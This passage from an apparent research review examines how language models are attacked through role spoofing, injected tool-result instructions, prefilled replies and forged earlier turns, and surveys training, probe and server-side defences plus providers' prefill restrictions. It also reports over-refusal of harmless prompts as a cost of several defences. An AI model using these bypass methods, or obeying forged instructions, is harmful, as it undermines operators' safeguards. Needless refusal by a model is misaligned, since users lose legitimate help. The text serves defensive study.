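Post-training seems to give the markers much of this power. In three pairs of base and chat models, the chat model always favoured the attacker's tool more strongly when the marker was real. This makes sense because post-training data contains these tokens only where a turn really begins or ends.

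Splitting the markers is still only a partial defence. Zhan and colleagues let a simulated attacker try more than 100 alternative spellings on each model and keep the best one. The attack's success rate came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the undefended rate. Some ordinary tokens have internal representations close to those of the special tokens, and the model treats them similarly.

### Text that sounds like someone else

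Commercial providers run the tokenizer themselves, so an outside attacker can usually send only imitations of role tokens. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, tested whether imitations are enough. They placed fake user messages in tool results, using both imitation markers and wording typical of a user. For comparison, they had the real user request the same malicious tasks, taken from the office-work part of AgentDojo, a test of AI agents.

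| Model, from highest ratio to lowest | Task done when a tool result asks | Task done when the user asks | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% |

Although Claude Opus 5 turned down most of these tasks, it was about as likely to do them for an impostor as for the user. In a simpler test with harmless tasks, the impostor succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%. The researchers let the attacker insert any text into the tool result. Real tools may filter or escape some of it, so these rates are probably higher than an attacker would get in practice.

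A model could avoid the error simply by finding the last real marker and reading the role token beside it. But in ordinary conversations, guessing the speaker from style or from anything that looks like a marker also works nearly every time, so training does little to teach the stricter rule. Edelman and colleagues asked models who had written a given passage. Imitation markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading content.

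After the researchers retrained Qwen3.5-27B to ignore misleading content, it handled new examples of that kind very well but was still misled by imitations of Qwen's own markers. Retraining on imitation markers gave no protection against misleading content.

Ye and colleagues looked for the same confusion inside open models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the tags of five roles (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool) and trained a probe to identify the role from the model's internal state. Because only the tags differed, the probe could learn only their effect. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening. On gpt-oss-20b, the probe gave the model's own reasoning a reasoning score of 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when user tags enclosed the whole conversation. Across four models and 200 real conversations, users' text inside tool tags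 still received a user score of 76% to 88%.

The score also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest. Text that imitated a model's reasoning had a similar effect. Rewording it to remove the style while keeping the argument cut its success rate from 61% to 10%.

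Ye and colleagues' conclusion that style overrides tags is too strong as a general rule, given how much real markers mattered on Llama, GLM and Seed-OSS. Ye and colleagues changed the tags around a passage and read the model's internal state, while Zhan and colleagues changed the tokens of a forged turn and counted actions. Models seem to combine style and tags in proportions that vary by model, as Edelman and colleagues found.

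These tests directly measure whether a model obeys someone without the authority to instruct it. They are weaker evidence of whether it follows an operator's policy, because most of the attacks impersonated the user and gave the agent a new task when it had no standing rule to break.

### Marking the source of each token

If models can't reliably infer who wrote a passage, the software around them can mark the source in a way that text can't imitate. StruQ does this with separate input channels for the developer's prompt and the data. A program joins the two with reserved delimiters and deletes any copies of those delimiters from the data. Chen and colleagues then trained base models to answer only the developer's prompt, using ordinary tasks, about half of which had an extra instruction planted in the data.

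| Attack on StruQ | Llama-7B, before and after | Mistral-7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Fake turn with the real delimiters | 96% → 0% | 96% → 0% |
| Fake turn with near-identical delimiters | 96% → 1% | 96% → 1% |
| Injections refined by another model (TAP) | 97% → 9% | 100% → 36% |
| Suffix search (GCG) | 97% → 58% | 99% → 56% |

StruQ stopped nearly all hand-written attacks but was much weaker against attacks found by automated search. It reduced usefulness by about one point on Mistral and not at all on Llama.

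Delimiters mark only the edges of a passage. Segment embeddings mark every token. A model turns each token x into a vector E[x] before doing anything else, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a second learned vector for its source:

input vector = E[x] + S[h]

where h is 0 for system text, 1 for user text, 2 for data and 3 for the model's output. They report average gains in robustness of up to 15.75% against injections in data, and up to 18.68% on a broader set of attacks that included harmful requests and attempts to extract the system message.

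Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the vectors of data tokens instead. They group the numbers in each vector into pairs and turn every pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

Instruction tokens keep their usual vectors, so the same word has a different vector depending on its source. Zverev and colleagues trained six base models of 7 to 13 billion parameters this way on ordinary tasks, without attack examples. Average attack success was 4.9% on one set of injected texts, compared with 14.7% for the same models trained with delimiters and an explanatory prompt. On another set, it was 28.1% compared with 45.6%. When the researchers gave injected text the same vectors as instructions, the model followed it almost twice as often, so much of the protection came from the rotation itself.

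In the same study, segment embeddings barely improved on delimiters. The two groups used different training data and baselines, so it is unclear which result is more typical. Edelman and colleagues add that the work on segment embeddings didn't test forged special tokens.

ASIDE also directly tests policy-following, with a user trying to make the model break its system instructions. The rotation lowered the attack success rate by 8.6 and 9.4 points on two collections and by 2.7 points on a third. On RuLES, which tests whether models keep to simple rules, the rate stayed at about 72%. Marking a message as the user's evidently doesn't make these models put the operator's rules first.

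All three methods rely on a label from outside the text. StruQ's security analysis assumes that the attacker can change the data but not the prompt, and ASIDE assumes that the system's design fixes each token's role. This suits a developer whose application reads strangers' emails, because the software can identify which text is the email.

Labeling text by role doesn't help against a caller who writes the entire input. If the server accepts the caller's labels, the caller can mark any sentence as the operator's. If the server labels the whole input as data, the model should ignore every instruction in it, including legitimate ones. A server could still label prefilled text differently from the model's own words, which might reduce the prefill's influence, but none of these studies tested that. Someone who has the weights also runs the step that attaches the labels, and can change or skip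 it.

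## Methods that make refusal less dependent on format

Some methods for strengthening refusal change the model's weights, so the protection is included when the model is released. Others run in the serving software, the program that passes text to the model and returns its replies, and protect the model only while the operator keeps them on. Labels on tokens have the same limit, because they protect a model only while the operator's software attaches them.

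A good method should work on attacks that its developers didn't train against, leave ordinary abilities mostly intact and remain effective after further training. Nearly all the evidence concerns prefills. The adversarial training that Jiang and colleagues gave Vicuna still appears to be the main defence that has been tested, in published work, against removing the template.

### Spare routes to refusal

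A model's refusal direction is the difference between its average internal states for harmful and harmless requests. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) removed this direction from Llama-3-8B's internal states, and harmful requests then succeeded 92.0% of the time. Coalson and Hong call such a model fail-open because losing one component is enough to disable refusal, whereas a fail-closed model would keep refusing after that loss.

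Their training tries to build spare routes to refusal over ten rounds, each with three steps:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Remove that direction, and all those from earlier rounds, from the model's internal states.
3. Train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests while those directions are missing, and to answer 4,700 harmless ones much as it did originally, with nothing removed.

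If the columns of a matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions found so far, the second step replaces each internal state h with

h − QQᵀh

which is h without any component along those directions. The model can then improve at refusing only by finding another way to do it.

This seems to work as intended. On the finished Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions raised the attack success rate from 0% to only 1%. In a control that removed only the newest direction in each round, the rate rose to 97%. Across five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, the average success rate of six jailbreaks fell from 28.4% to 1.6%.

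The training included no prefills, so prefilling is a fair test of an unseen attack. Coalson and Hong supplied the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant reply. The average success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but prefills still succeeded 83.5% to 87.5% of the time on Llama-3-8B, compared with an average of about 6% on the other four models.

Llama-3-8B was also the model that best resisted the six jailbreaks after training, at 0.5%. Having several routes to refusal evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to prefills, possibly because spare routes help only if at least one stays active, and a compliant opening may weaken them all at once. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need explicit training on prefills.

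Average accuracy on six general tests fell only slightly, from 63.4% to 62.9%. Over-refusal was a larger problem. On 50 XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, the average share answered fell from 92.4% to 79.6%, and on Llama-2 it fell from 72% to 46%. The training data included 200 other XSTest prompts, so over-refusal could be worse on unfamiliar material. All five models answer without a reasoning stage.

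### Training on many openings

Explicit training on prefills can work on Llama-3-8B. In *SafeThinker*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of the model with Qi and colleagues' recipe, in which a refusal follows the start of a harmful answer. Prefills of 10 to 40 tokens succeeded 68.5% to 81.5% of the time on the original model and 0.6% of the time on the copy. However, the test prefills were also the beginnings of harmful answers, so the copy had been trained against this kind of attack.

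Part of SafeThinker also runs in the serving software. A small classifier blocks requests it confidently rates as harmful and sends those it confidently rates as harmless to the trained copy. For uncertain requests, the software combines the predictions of the copy and the original model. The full system let through 3.3% to 5.5% of prefills, more than the trained copy alone, but did better against other jailbreaks. Its MT-Bench score fell from 6.56 to 6.39.

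Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, train on a wider range of openings. Their main target is abliteration, which has to estimate the refusal direction before it can remove it. INSEP makes that estimate less useful by training the model until harmful and harmless requests overlap along the direction. It measures their separation as

d = (m₁ − m₀)² / (v₁ + v₀)

where m₁ and v₁ are the mean and variance of the harmful requests' positions along the direction, and m₀ and v₀ are those of the harmless ones. The full training loss is

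λ₁ d/d₀ + λ₂R + λ₃C + λ₄P

where d₀ is the separation at the start and the λs are weights. R is low when the model keeps its original refusals, and C is low when it keeps its original answers to harmless requests. P is low when it refuses after a compliant opening, which the software draws at random from a pool of 86 for every harmful request at every step. The pool runs from formal to terse and includes headings, numbered steps and the start of a code block.

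Brugere and colleagues tested with openings from outside the pool. Some were an acceptance phrase followed by a colon and a line break, and others were the request rewritten as a title. A classifier scored the harm in each reply from 0 to 1. The average prefill score across eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters fell from 0.339 to 0.036.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B show why the harm score should be used alongside other measures. ART is another defence against abliteration. Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model to refuse while an adversary disturbs its internal states.

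| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Harm score, prefill | Harmless requests refused | Replies that address the question | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.101 | 5.1% | 98.7% | 78.2% |
| INSEP | 0.022 | 6.4% | 99.5% | 78.3% |
| LAT | 0.002 | 8.1% | 83.3% | 77.5% |
| ART | 0.302 | 5.8% | 96.6% | 77.7% |

LAT has the lowest harm score, but about one in six of its replies doesn't address the question. On the smallest Llama model, LAT refused 87% of harmless requests. ART also trains on harmful openings, but it left Qwen more vulnerable to prefills than before, so adding such examples doesn't always help.

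INSEP reduces ordinary ability only slightly on most models. The worst case is Microsoft's Phi-4, which refused 21.7% of harmless requests after INSEP training, while none of the undefended models refused more than 10.3%. Only part of the benefit comes from training on the 86 openings. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B without that part, its prefill score was 0.062, about halfway between the scores for the undefended model and the full method.

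The test openings were new strings, but they were short agreements and headings, which the training pool also contained. Brugere and colleagues didn't test prefills that run for hundreds of tokens, or the imitation system messages and invented citations that worked best for Struppek and colleagues. INSEP's results therefore show that refusal can carry over to new wordings of a compliant opening, but not that it holds up against prefills in general.

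### Putting the header back

*Any-Depth Alignment* deals mainly with long prefills and proposes a method for the serving software. To create the prefills, the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to misbehave and collected harmful answers that averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They then prefilled other models' responses with the beginnings of these answers and looked for a refusal phrase in the next 50 tokens.

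A 25-token prefill cut the undefended open models' refusal rates on AdvBench from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, withstood longer prefills but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. Phrase matching identified the refusals, so some replies not counted as refusals may have been harmless or incoherent.

The simpler version of the defence uses the assistant header like this:

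1. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the server makes a temporary copy of the conversation so far.
2. It adds the assistant header to the end of the copy, as if a new reply were starting.
3. The model writes up to 20 tokens after the header.
4. If those tokens contain a refusal, the server sends the refusal to the user and stops the original reply.
5. Otherwise the server discards the copy, and the original reply continues.

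This method needs no training, and it restored Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to above 95%, even after 500-token prefills. But it depends on the model's tendency to refuse at the start of a turn, and worked less well on DeepSeek models with weaker safety training.

The other version uses a linear probe to detect harm instead of waiting for the model to write a refusal. The server adds the header to the copy and gives the probe the model's internal state at that point. If the probe detects harm, the server stops the reply. The researchers trained the probe on about 30,000 harmful and harmless conversations. On held-out conversations, it was more than 99.5% accurate when it used the internal state at the header, and clearly less accurate at the last token of the reply. This fits the evidence that models represent harm internally while writing it but don't act on that information.

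The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B refused, or the server stopped the reply, after a 500-token prefill:

| Defence | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Retraining with Qi and colleagues' recipe | 58.1% | 47.0% |
| Header, then a short continuation | 90.8% | 79.2% |
| Header, then the probe | 100.0% | 99.7% |

The probe worked about equally well at every length tested, up to 2,500 tokens. Its training conversations came from different collections than the test requests, so the results are better evidence about unseen attacks than a test on familiar data would be. It also reduced the average success rate of four prompt-based jailbreaks on Gemma-2-9B from more than 50% to 2%.

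Over-refusal was low. The probe raised false alarms on 0.4% of XSTest prompts and on at most 1.8% of the questions in each of seven ordinary benchmarks. The version that waits for a refusal raised false alarms on 6.2% of XSTest prompts. Undefended Gemma already refused 14.0% of the same prompts, so these figures must exclude the model's own refusals. Each probe check takes about 25 milliseconds regardless of the reply's length, but a few harmful tokens may reach the user before the server stops the reply.

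Since the server adds the header, the method could in principle protect a raw completion interface even when the caller omits it. The published prefill tests kept the template, so they don't show whether the header works as well after text with no other sign of a conversation.

Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, try to keep refusal active from the start of the prefill. They tracked signals of harm and refusal through the prefill, token by token. Both weakened, but the refusal signal fell to the level typical of harmless requests while the harm signal stayed above it. Their software reads both signals at the assistant header, before the prefill begins, and sets a target for the refusal signal:

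target = ρ × max(refusal at the header, harm at the header)

where ρ controls the strength of the correction. It then raises the refusal signal wherever it falls below the target during the prefill, and corrects it again if it drops during the rest of the reply. Requests that look harmless at the header are left alone. Yang and colleagues report much lower attack success on four open models, for short and long prefills alike, with little loss of reasoning ability. The method takes its target from the header, so a caller who can omit the header could remove the reading on which the correction depends.

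Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, exploit shallow alignment instead of reducing it. In their tests, every refusal by Llama-2 began with "I", so their software starts every Llama-2 reply with that token. Harmless answers can also begin with "I", which limits the loss of usability. But a prefill occupies the first-token position, which this defence needs, and none of the eight attacks they tested was a prefill.

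### Examples in the prompt

An operator who can't retrain the model or change how it generates text can still put examples in the prompt. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, tested two kinds. In one, an assistant refuses a harmful request outright. In the other, it begins to agree, then writes "However" and refuses. These are attack success rates after a six-token prefill, according to a judge model:

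| Model | AdvBench, no examples | AdvBench, plain refusals | AdvBench, "However" | SORRY-Bench, no examples | SORRY-Bench, "However" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 86.7% | 28.3% | 0.2% | 69.6% | 18.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 91.3% | 86.0% | 4.0% | 64.4% | 49.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 92.5% | 93.7% | 15.0% | 68.2% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.9% | 22.3% | 1.0% | 42.0% | 37.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.4% | 93.3% | 63.1% | 74.7% | 71.6% |

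Examples of plain refusals had almost no effect on most models, probably because they show how to begin a response with a refusal, and the caller has already written the beginning. The "However" examples, which show how to switch to a refusal partway through, worked much better on AdvBench. On SORRY-Bench, which covers a wider range of requests, they made only a modest difference on every model in the table except Falcon.

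The "However" examples also did poorly against combined attacks. On a third collection, prefills alone succeeded 10% of the time on Vicuna-7B with the examples in place. Adding any of three well-known jailbreak prompts raised this to 72–78%. The examples also made most of the models refuse many more harmless requests, and larger models had the same problem. Xue and colleagues conclude that this over-refusal is the main obstacle to using the method.

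A caller with raw completion access can also leave the examples out, unless the server adds them afterwards.

### Judging the whole answer

Refusal training teaches a model to choose between helping and declining, usually in its first few words. OpenAI has moved towards training on the safety of the whole answer, which might make those words matter less. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5.

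The model first learns to reason about the safety policy and choose one of three responses: a full answer, a limited answer without operational detail, or a refusal with safer alternatives. In reinforcement learning, two reward models then score each final answer, and the reward is

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. Suppose that a detailed dangerous answer gets h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal gets h = 0.2 and s = 1, and a useful general answer gets h = 0.7 and s = 1. The rewards are 0, 0.2 and 0.7, so the model does best by helping as far as it safely can.

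Such a model is likely to depend less on how its reply opens. Many of its training replies begin helpfully but leave out dangerous details, so a cooperative first sentence no longer implies that the rest will comply. Training also gives the model practice at deciding, well past the first few tokens, which details to include.

The argument against this is that the rewards apply only to replies the model writes itself, so the model still gets little practice at stopping partway through a dangerous answer, which Qi and colleagues blame for shallow alignment. The model still usually refuses plainly malicious requests, so for those the opening of the reply may matter as much as before. The model also learns to consider the policy in its reasoning stage, which a caller with enough control could skip.

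No one appears to have published a prefill test of safe-completion training. Yuan and colleagues evaluated their models on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, without prefills. They also trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions. Giving both models the same prefills would directly measure the effect of the training method.

On prompts about biological risks, 42.7% of the unsafe answers from o3, an older refusal-trained model, were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of those from GPT-5 Thinking. The two models differ in many other ways, but the matched pair showed a similar shift towards less harmful unsafe answers on the ChatGPT prompts. If that shift holds after a prefill, attackers would get less useful answers even if the attack success rate stayed the same.

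The closest method tested with a prefill is in *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), which trains a model to plan an answer and check its safety before replying. Adding a prefill to four kinds of harmful prompt lowered the average safety score of a Llama-3.1-8B model by only 3.68%. The prefill began inside the safety check, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the caller skipped the check.

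### After further training

Further fine-tuning can quickly remove the protection gained from training on prefills. In one test from *Any-Depth Alignment*, a version of Gemma-2-9B retrained with Qi and colleagues' recipe refused about 90% of the time after a 100-token prefill. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary harmless instructions, it refused about 10% of the time. A customer who fine-tunes a model on harmless data could therefore remove the protection without meaning to.

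Other training methods may last longer. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that safety training is shallow because it leaves some of the base model's preferences in place. It adds a training stage that targets the tokens the base model still favours. Across four model families, prefill success rates fell from 23–96% to 0.5–44%, which still leaves one family poorly protected. The paper reports that the retrained models kept more of their safety after training on harmless instructions.

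Deliberately harmful training is a much harder test. Brugere and colleagues trained defended versions of Llama-3.2-1B on harmful data for 100 steps. The harm score was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 with no defence, and none of the seven defences changed the score by more than 0.07. INSEP resists abliteration on the same model, where the strongest attack scored 0.146 with INSEP and 0.832 without it. Coalson and Hong also report strong resistance to removing the refusal direction, but they report no test after further training.

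The probe from *Any-Depth Alignment* did far better. After 1,000 steps of harmless training, it still stopped more than 99% of replies that began with a 100-token prefill. After harmful training, it stopped about 90% on Gemma-2-9B and nearly all on Llama-2. The training had changed what the models wrote much more than it had changed the internal signal the probe reads.

This is most useful to a company that lets customers fine-tune a model but runs the fine-tuned model on its own servers, because the customer can change the weights but can't switch off the probe. Someone who downloads the weights can leave the probe out. Even on a company's servers, the result may not hold against a customer who targets the probe. Brugere and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers altered a model's internal states to evade this kind of classifier without changing the model's behaviour.

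## How hosted APIs restrict what callers can write

A company that runs a model on its own servers can add probes and filters, but it can also take the simpler step of rejecting the kinds of text that weaken refusals. The large commercial providers used to accept any string. They now mostly accept lists of messages, and some restrict what those lists can contain.

### From raw strings to messages

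Anthropic's old Text Completions interface accepted raw strings, in which programmers typed the speaker labels by hand. They could prefill a response without a separate feature by ending the string partway through the assistant's turn.

The Messages API writes the markers itself but still allows prefill, which Anthropic's migration guide presents as a way to get the same result as before. The guide gives no safety reason for the switch. The change ended raw completion but left prefill, which appears to be the stronger attack because, in the ChatBug tests, starting the reply with fixed text worked better than removing the template on all four open models. Anthropic removed Text Completions from its Python library in August 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

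OpenAI's completions endpoint now serves only three old models, so it gives no raw access to a current one. OpenAI has also declined to add prefill to its chat interface. Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, quotes an OpenAI engineer who told a customer in a forum reply that the trouble with prefill is that "it's so effective, it gets around some of our policy/safety training". This is one engineer's comment, but it is a more direct explanation than Anthropic has given.

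### The end of prefill on Claude

Anthropic used to promote prefill. Its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* called it a powerful technique and recommended it for producing structured data, skipping introductory remarks and keeping a role-playing model in character. In January 2025, the company extended prefill to requests that use tools.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and its release notes stated without explanation that the model does not support prefill. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a report on its abilities and safety, lists the removal among its safety findings and calls prefill "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models", but attributes the removal only to "a change to our API". Safety is a reasonable guess at the motive, though Anthropic has not confirmed it.

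Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also rejected prefill when they launched in June 2026, and Anthropic warned in October that Haiku 5.5 may do the same. Prefill is also becoming less available because Anthropic is retiring its older models. According to its early November release notes, Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only models from before the 4.6 generation that it had neither retired nor scheduled for retirement.

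Since Opus 4.7, several Claude models have also rejected non-default sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. Qi and colleagues had found that varying these settings got harmful answers from Llama-2 on more than half of their requests. Anthropic doesn't connect the restriction to this finding in its release notes.

### How susceptible the Claude models were

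Four months before the removal, Anthropic had expected prefill to be "only a minor avenue for misuse". For the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, it used another model as an auditor to write prefills for hundreds of harmful scenarios. A general phrase of agreement had almost no effect, because Sonnet 4.5 turned the sentence into a refusal. More specific prefills occasionally worked, but Sonnet 4.5 usually produced only a few words of harmful content before it refused.

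The two assessments are hard to reconcile if they describe the same models. "Prior models" in the later card may include much older ones, such as Claude 3 Opus, against which prefills often worked in 2024. Prefill length may also matter. In the *Any-Depth Alignment* tests, Claude Sonnet 4 seldom refused after a 100-token harmful prefill, and Anthropic's auditor scored Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 about equally on prefills. An attacker could generate such a prefill with an open-weight model that no longer refuses. The "minor avenue" estimate is probably right for short prefills and may be too optimistic for long ones.

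The Opus 4.6 card distinguishes between two kinds of prefill. A partial-turn prefill is the kind discussed so far, an unfinished reply that the model continues. In a full-turn prefill, the caller invents an earlier exchange in which the model cooperated, then asks for more. In the notation of the six-part string, the model reads

x = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m₁ ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂ ⊕ a ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m₂ ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

where m₁ and m₂ are the caller's messages and a is a reply that the model never wrote. The Messages API still accepts this, because developers have good reasons to send earlier turns.

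Anthropic calls partial-turn prefills more powerful, which fits the evidence on why refusal depends on the start of the turn. After a full-turn prefill, the model starts from a new assistant header and generates its own first token, so it can still refuse. Opus 4.6 remained vulnerable to full-turn prefills, though slightly less than Opus 4.5. The card reports this as an average judge-model score over about 2,400 investigations, which can't be compared with an attack success rate.

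Anthropic's own auditor could still use partial-turn prefills on Opus 4.6, but the company told the judge that behaviour after such a prefill gave outsiders no opportunity for misuse and shouldn't count towards many of the scores. It also stopped reporting susceptibility to these prefills. The published scores therefore describe Opus 4.6 as customers can access it, and don't show how well the model itself resists partial-turn prefills, which the server now blocks.

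### What developers lost

The change broke working software. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change* (ProAndMax), a developer complains that there was no deprecation period and offers a wrapper that turns each prefill into a system prompt instruction. On the support forum for the discussion software Discourse, a user reports in *Discourse AI* that a bot that worked with Claude 4.5 returned an error on 4.6.

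Some programs had been sending prefills without their users' knowledge. In *Bug*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of the coding tool Antigravity describes tasks that ran for several minutes, used up credits and then failed. One of the errors, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, was that the model does not support prefill. The user suspected that the tool had added an unfinished assistant message to the conversation.

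Agno's toolkit had produced silent failures and malformed requests for the same reason, and it now adds a user message whenever a conversation ends with an assistant message. The server accepts these requests, but the added message turns a partial-turn prefill into a full-turn one. The model starts a new reply instead of finishing the old one, so a program that relied on an exact continuation may still need rewriting.

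For structured data, Anthropic had a replacement ready. Structured outputs left beta on the Claude API a week before Opus 4.6 arrived. The developer supplies a schema, which is a formal description of the fields that a reply must contain, and the server guarantees that the reply fits it. Systems of this kind usually work by excluding tokens that would break the format. If A is the set of tokens that the schema allows next, the server draws from

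p′(v) = p(v) / Σᵤ p(u)

where v is a token in A and the sum runs over every token u in A. All other tokens get a probability of zero.

Schema-constrained output is a better tool for data than prefill was. Prefilling an opening bracket only made the right format likely, while a schema enforces it to the end of the reply. The caller still has a little influence over the opening, since the bracket and field names come from the schema, but far less than free-text prefill allowed. A schema doesn't help a developer who wants to skip an introduction, hold a character's voice or resume an interrupted paragraph. For those uses, the main substitute is an instruction in the prompt, which the model may not follow exactly.

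### Which services still accept prefill

Do's survey covers only a few providers, but it is the broadest available. The table combines its findings with the documentation for DeepSeek and vLLM.

| Service | Assistant message at the end of the list |
|---|---|
| Claude API, models before 4.6 | Continued by the model |
| Claude API, 4.6 and later | Rejected |
| OpenAI's API | Rejected |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Azure | Accepted |
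| Google Vertex AI | Accepted for Gemini, rejected for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Amazon Bedrock, tested with DeepSeek-R1 and Llama | Rejected |
| DeepSeek's API | Continued by the model, as a beta setting |
| Self-hosted servers such as vLLM and Ollama | Accepted by default |

"Accepted" means only that the server returned no error. The server may still close the message and start a new turn instead of continuing it, which matters a great deal to an attacker.

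The evidence is thinnest for companies that host open-weight models. Bedrock is the only such host in Do's survey, and it rejected the attempt. A host that runs vLLM could offer customers both prefill and raw completion unless it turned them off. In Brůna and colleagues' experiment, prefill still worked in 2026 on the hosted models DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

### Trend Micro's test of hosted models

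Do also tested how often prefills succeed through these services. The article counts 11 models but gives results for ten. Each model received 420 attempts, with 14 kinds of attack tried on each of 30 requests. The goals were to make the model write malicious code or reveal its system prompt.

| Model | Where it ran | Successes out of 420 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Vertex AI | 66 | 15.7% |
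| Claude Sonnet 4 | Vertex AI | 35 | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Self-hosted | 14 | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Self-hosted | 13 | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | Azure | 6 | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Self-hosted | 3 | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | Azure | 2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Vertex AI | 0 | Blocked |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Bedrock | 0 | Blocked |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Bedrock | 0 | Blocked |

These rates are far below those for open-weight models in other studies. Commercial hosting can't be the main reason, because three of the models with low rates ran on Trend Micro's own servers. Qwen3-32B offers the clearest comparison. Its rate was 3.3% here, but Struppek and colleagues' best type of prefill succeeded on it 81.6% of the time with five tries per request.

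Part of the gap comes from how the two studies count successes. Do's rate is an average over every attempt, including the weakest kinds of attack, while Struppek and colleagues chose the best type of prefill and needed only one success in five tries. If each of the 30 requests was sent in all 14 forms, the 66 successes on Gemini could have come from as few as 5 requests or as many as 30, which would put the success rate per request anywhere from 17% to 100%.

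Counting can't explain the whole gap, though. Even if each of the 14 successes on Qwen3-32B came from a different request, the rate per request would be only 47%. The two studies also used different requests, and Do doesn't say how the scanner recognised a success.

Another possible cause is that some of these attacks were not partial-turn prefills. In one published example, the attacker's text opens a data object and its first field. GPT-4o replies with a complete new object that has a different field name. A model continuing the text would have filled in the open field, so Azure's server had probably closed the message and started a new turn. vLLM continues the final message only if the caller selects that option, and Do doesn't report whether it was on for the self-hosted models.

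The most effective attacks fit this explanation. They began with invented earlier turns in which the model had agreed to an unrestricted role, and they would still partly work on a server that closes the last message. Do's results therefore show that prefilled messages can weaken refusals on some commercial models, but they don't reliably estimate how often a true partial-turn prefill would succeed.

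### When the server carries the protection

The attacks on Bedrock never reached the models, so the two zeros there are due to Amazon's server. When prefilled, DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to most requests in Struppek and colleagues' tests, and Llama-3.1-8B did the same in Dotsinski and Eustratiadis's. Anyone who wants to prefill these models can download them or find a host that allows it.

The same rule is much more valuable for a model whose weights stay private. It works equally well against every wording, which no training method in the earlier tests did. It doesn't lower the model's accuracy, and a customer can't remove it by fine-tuning. Do recommends it to everyone who runs a model and writes that it doesn't affect normal use, but the broken Claude integrations contradict that claim.

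A server-side block on prefill protects a model only where the block is enforced. A company that offers the same model through several clouds could remove the block from one of them by changing its settings. Thieves who stole the weights could run the model without the block, and the model itself might have little resistance to prefill. If the company stops testing partial-turn prefills because customers can't send them, a new model could become more vulnerable without anyone noticing. The sensible course is to block prefill at the server and keep testing the model as if the block were absent, as Do also advises.

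### Preserved thinking

In 2026 Anthropic also began to restrict changes to earlier parts of a conversation. Its help article *Preserved thinking* describes the change as a measure against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on a stronger model's outputs without permission. The stronger model's reasoning is especially useful for this, so Anthropic encrypts Claude's. But some customers had found that they could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the part of the conversation that preceded the encrypted text.

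Let c₁ be everything the caller sends in the first request: the system prompt, the list of tools and the messages. The exchange then goes like this:

1. The model reads c₁, reasons and replies. The server returns the reply y₁ and the reasoning t₁, which it has encrypted in a "thinking block".
2. To continue the conversation, the caller adds a new message m₂ and sends back c₁ ⊕ t₁ ⊕ y₁ ⊕ m₂.
3. The server checks that the text in front of t₁ is still exactly c₁.
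4. If it is, the model can read its earlier reasoning and build on it.
5. If anything has changed, the server returns an error. The caller can choose instead to have the server drop t₁, and the model then answers without that reasoning.

Suppose a caller asks how many moons Mars has, receives an answer, and then changes "Mars" to "Jupiter" in the first message. The old reasoning no longer matches the question, so the server rejects the request or removes the reasoning.

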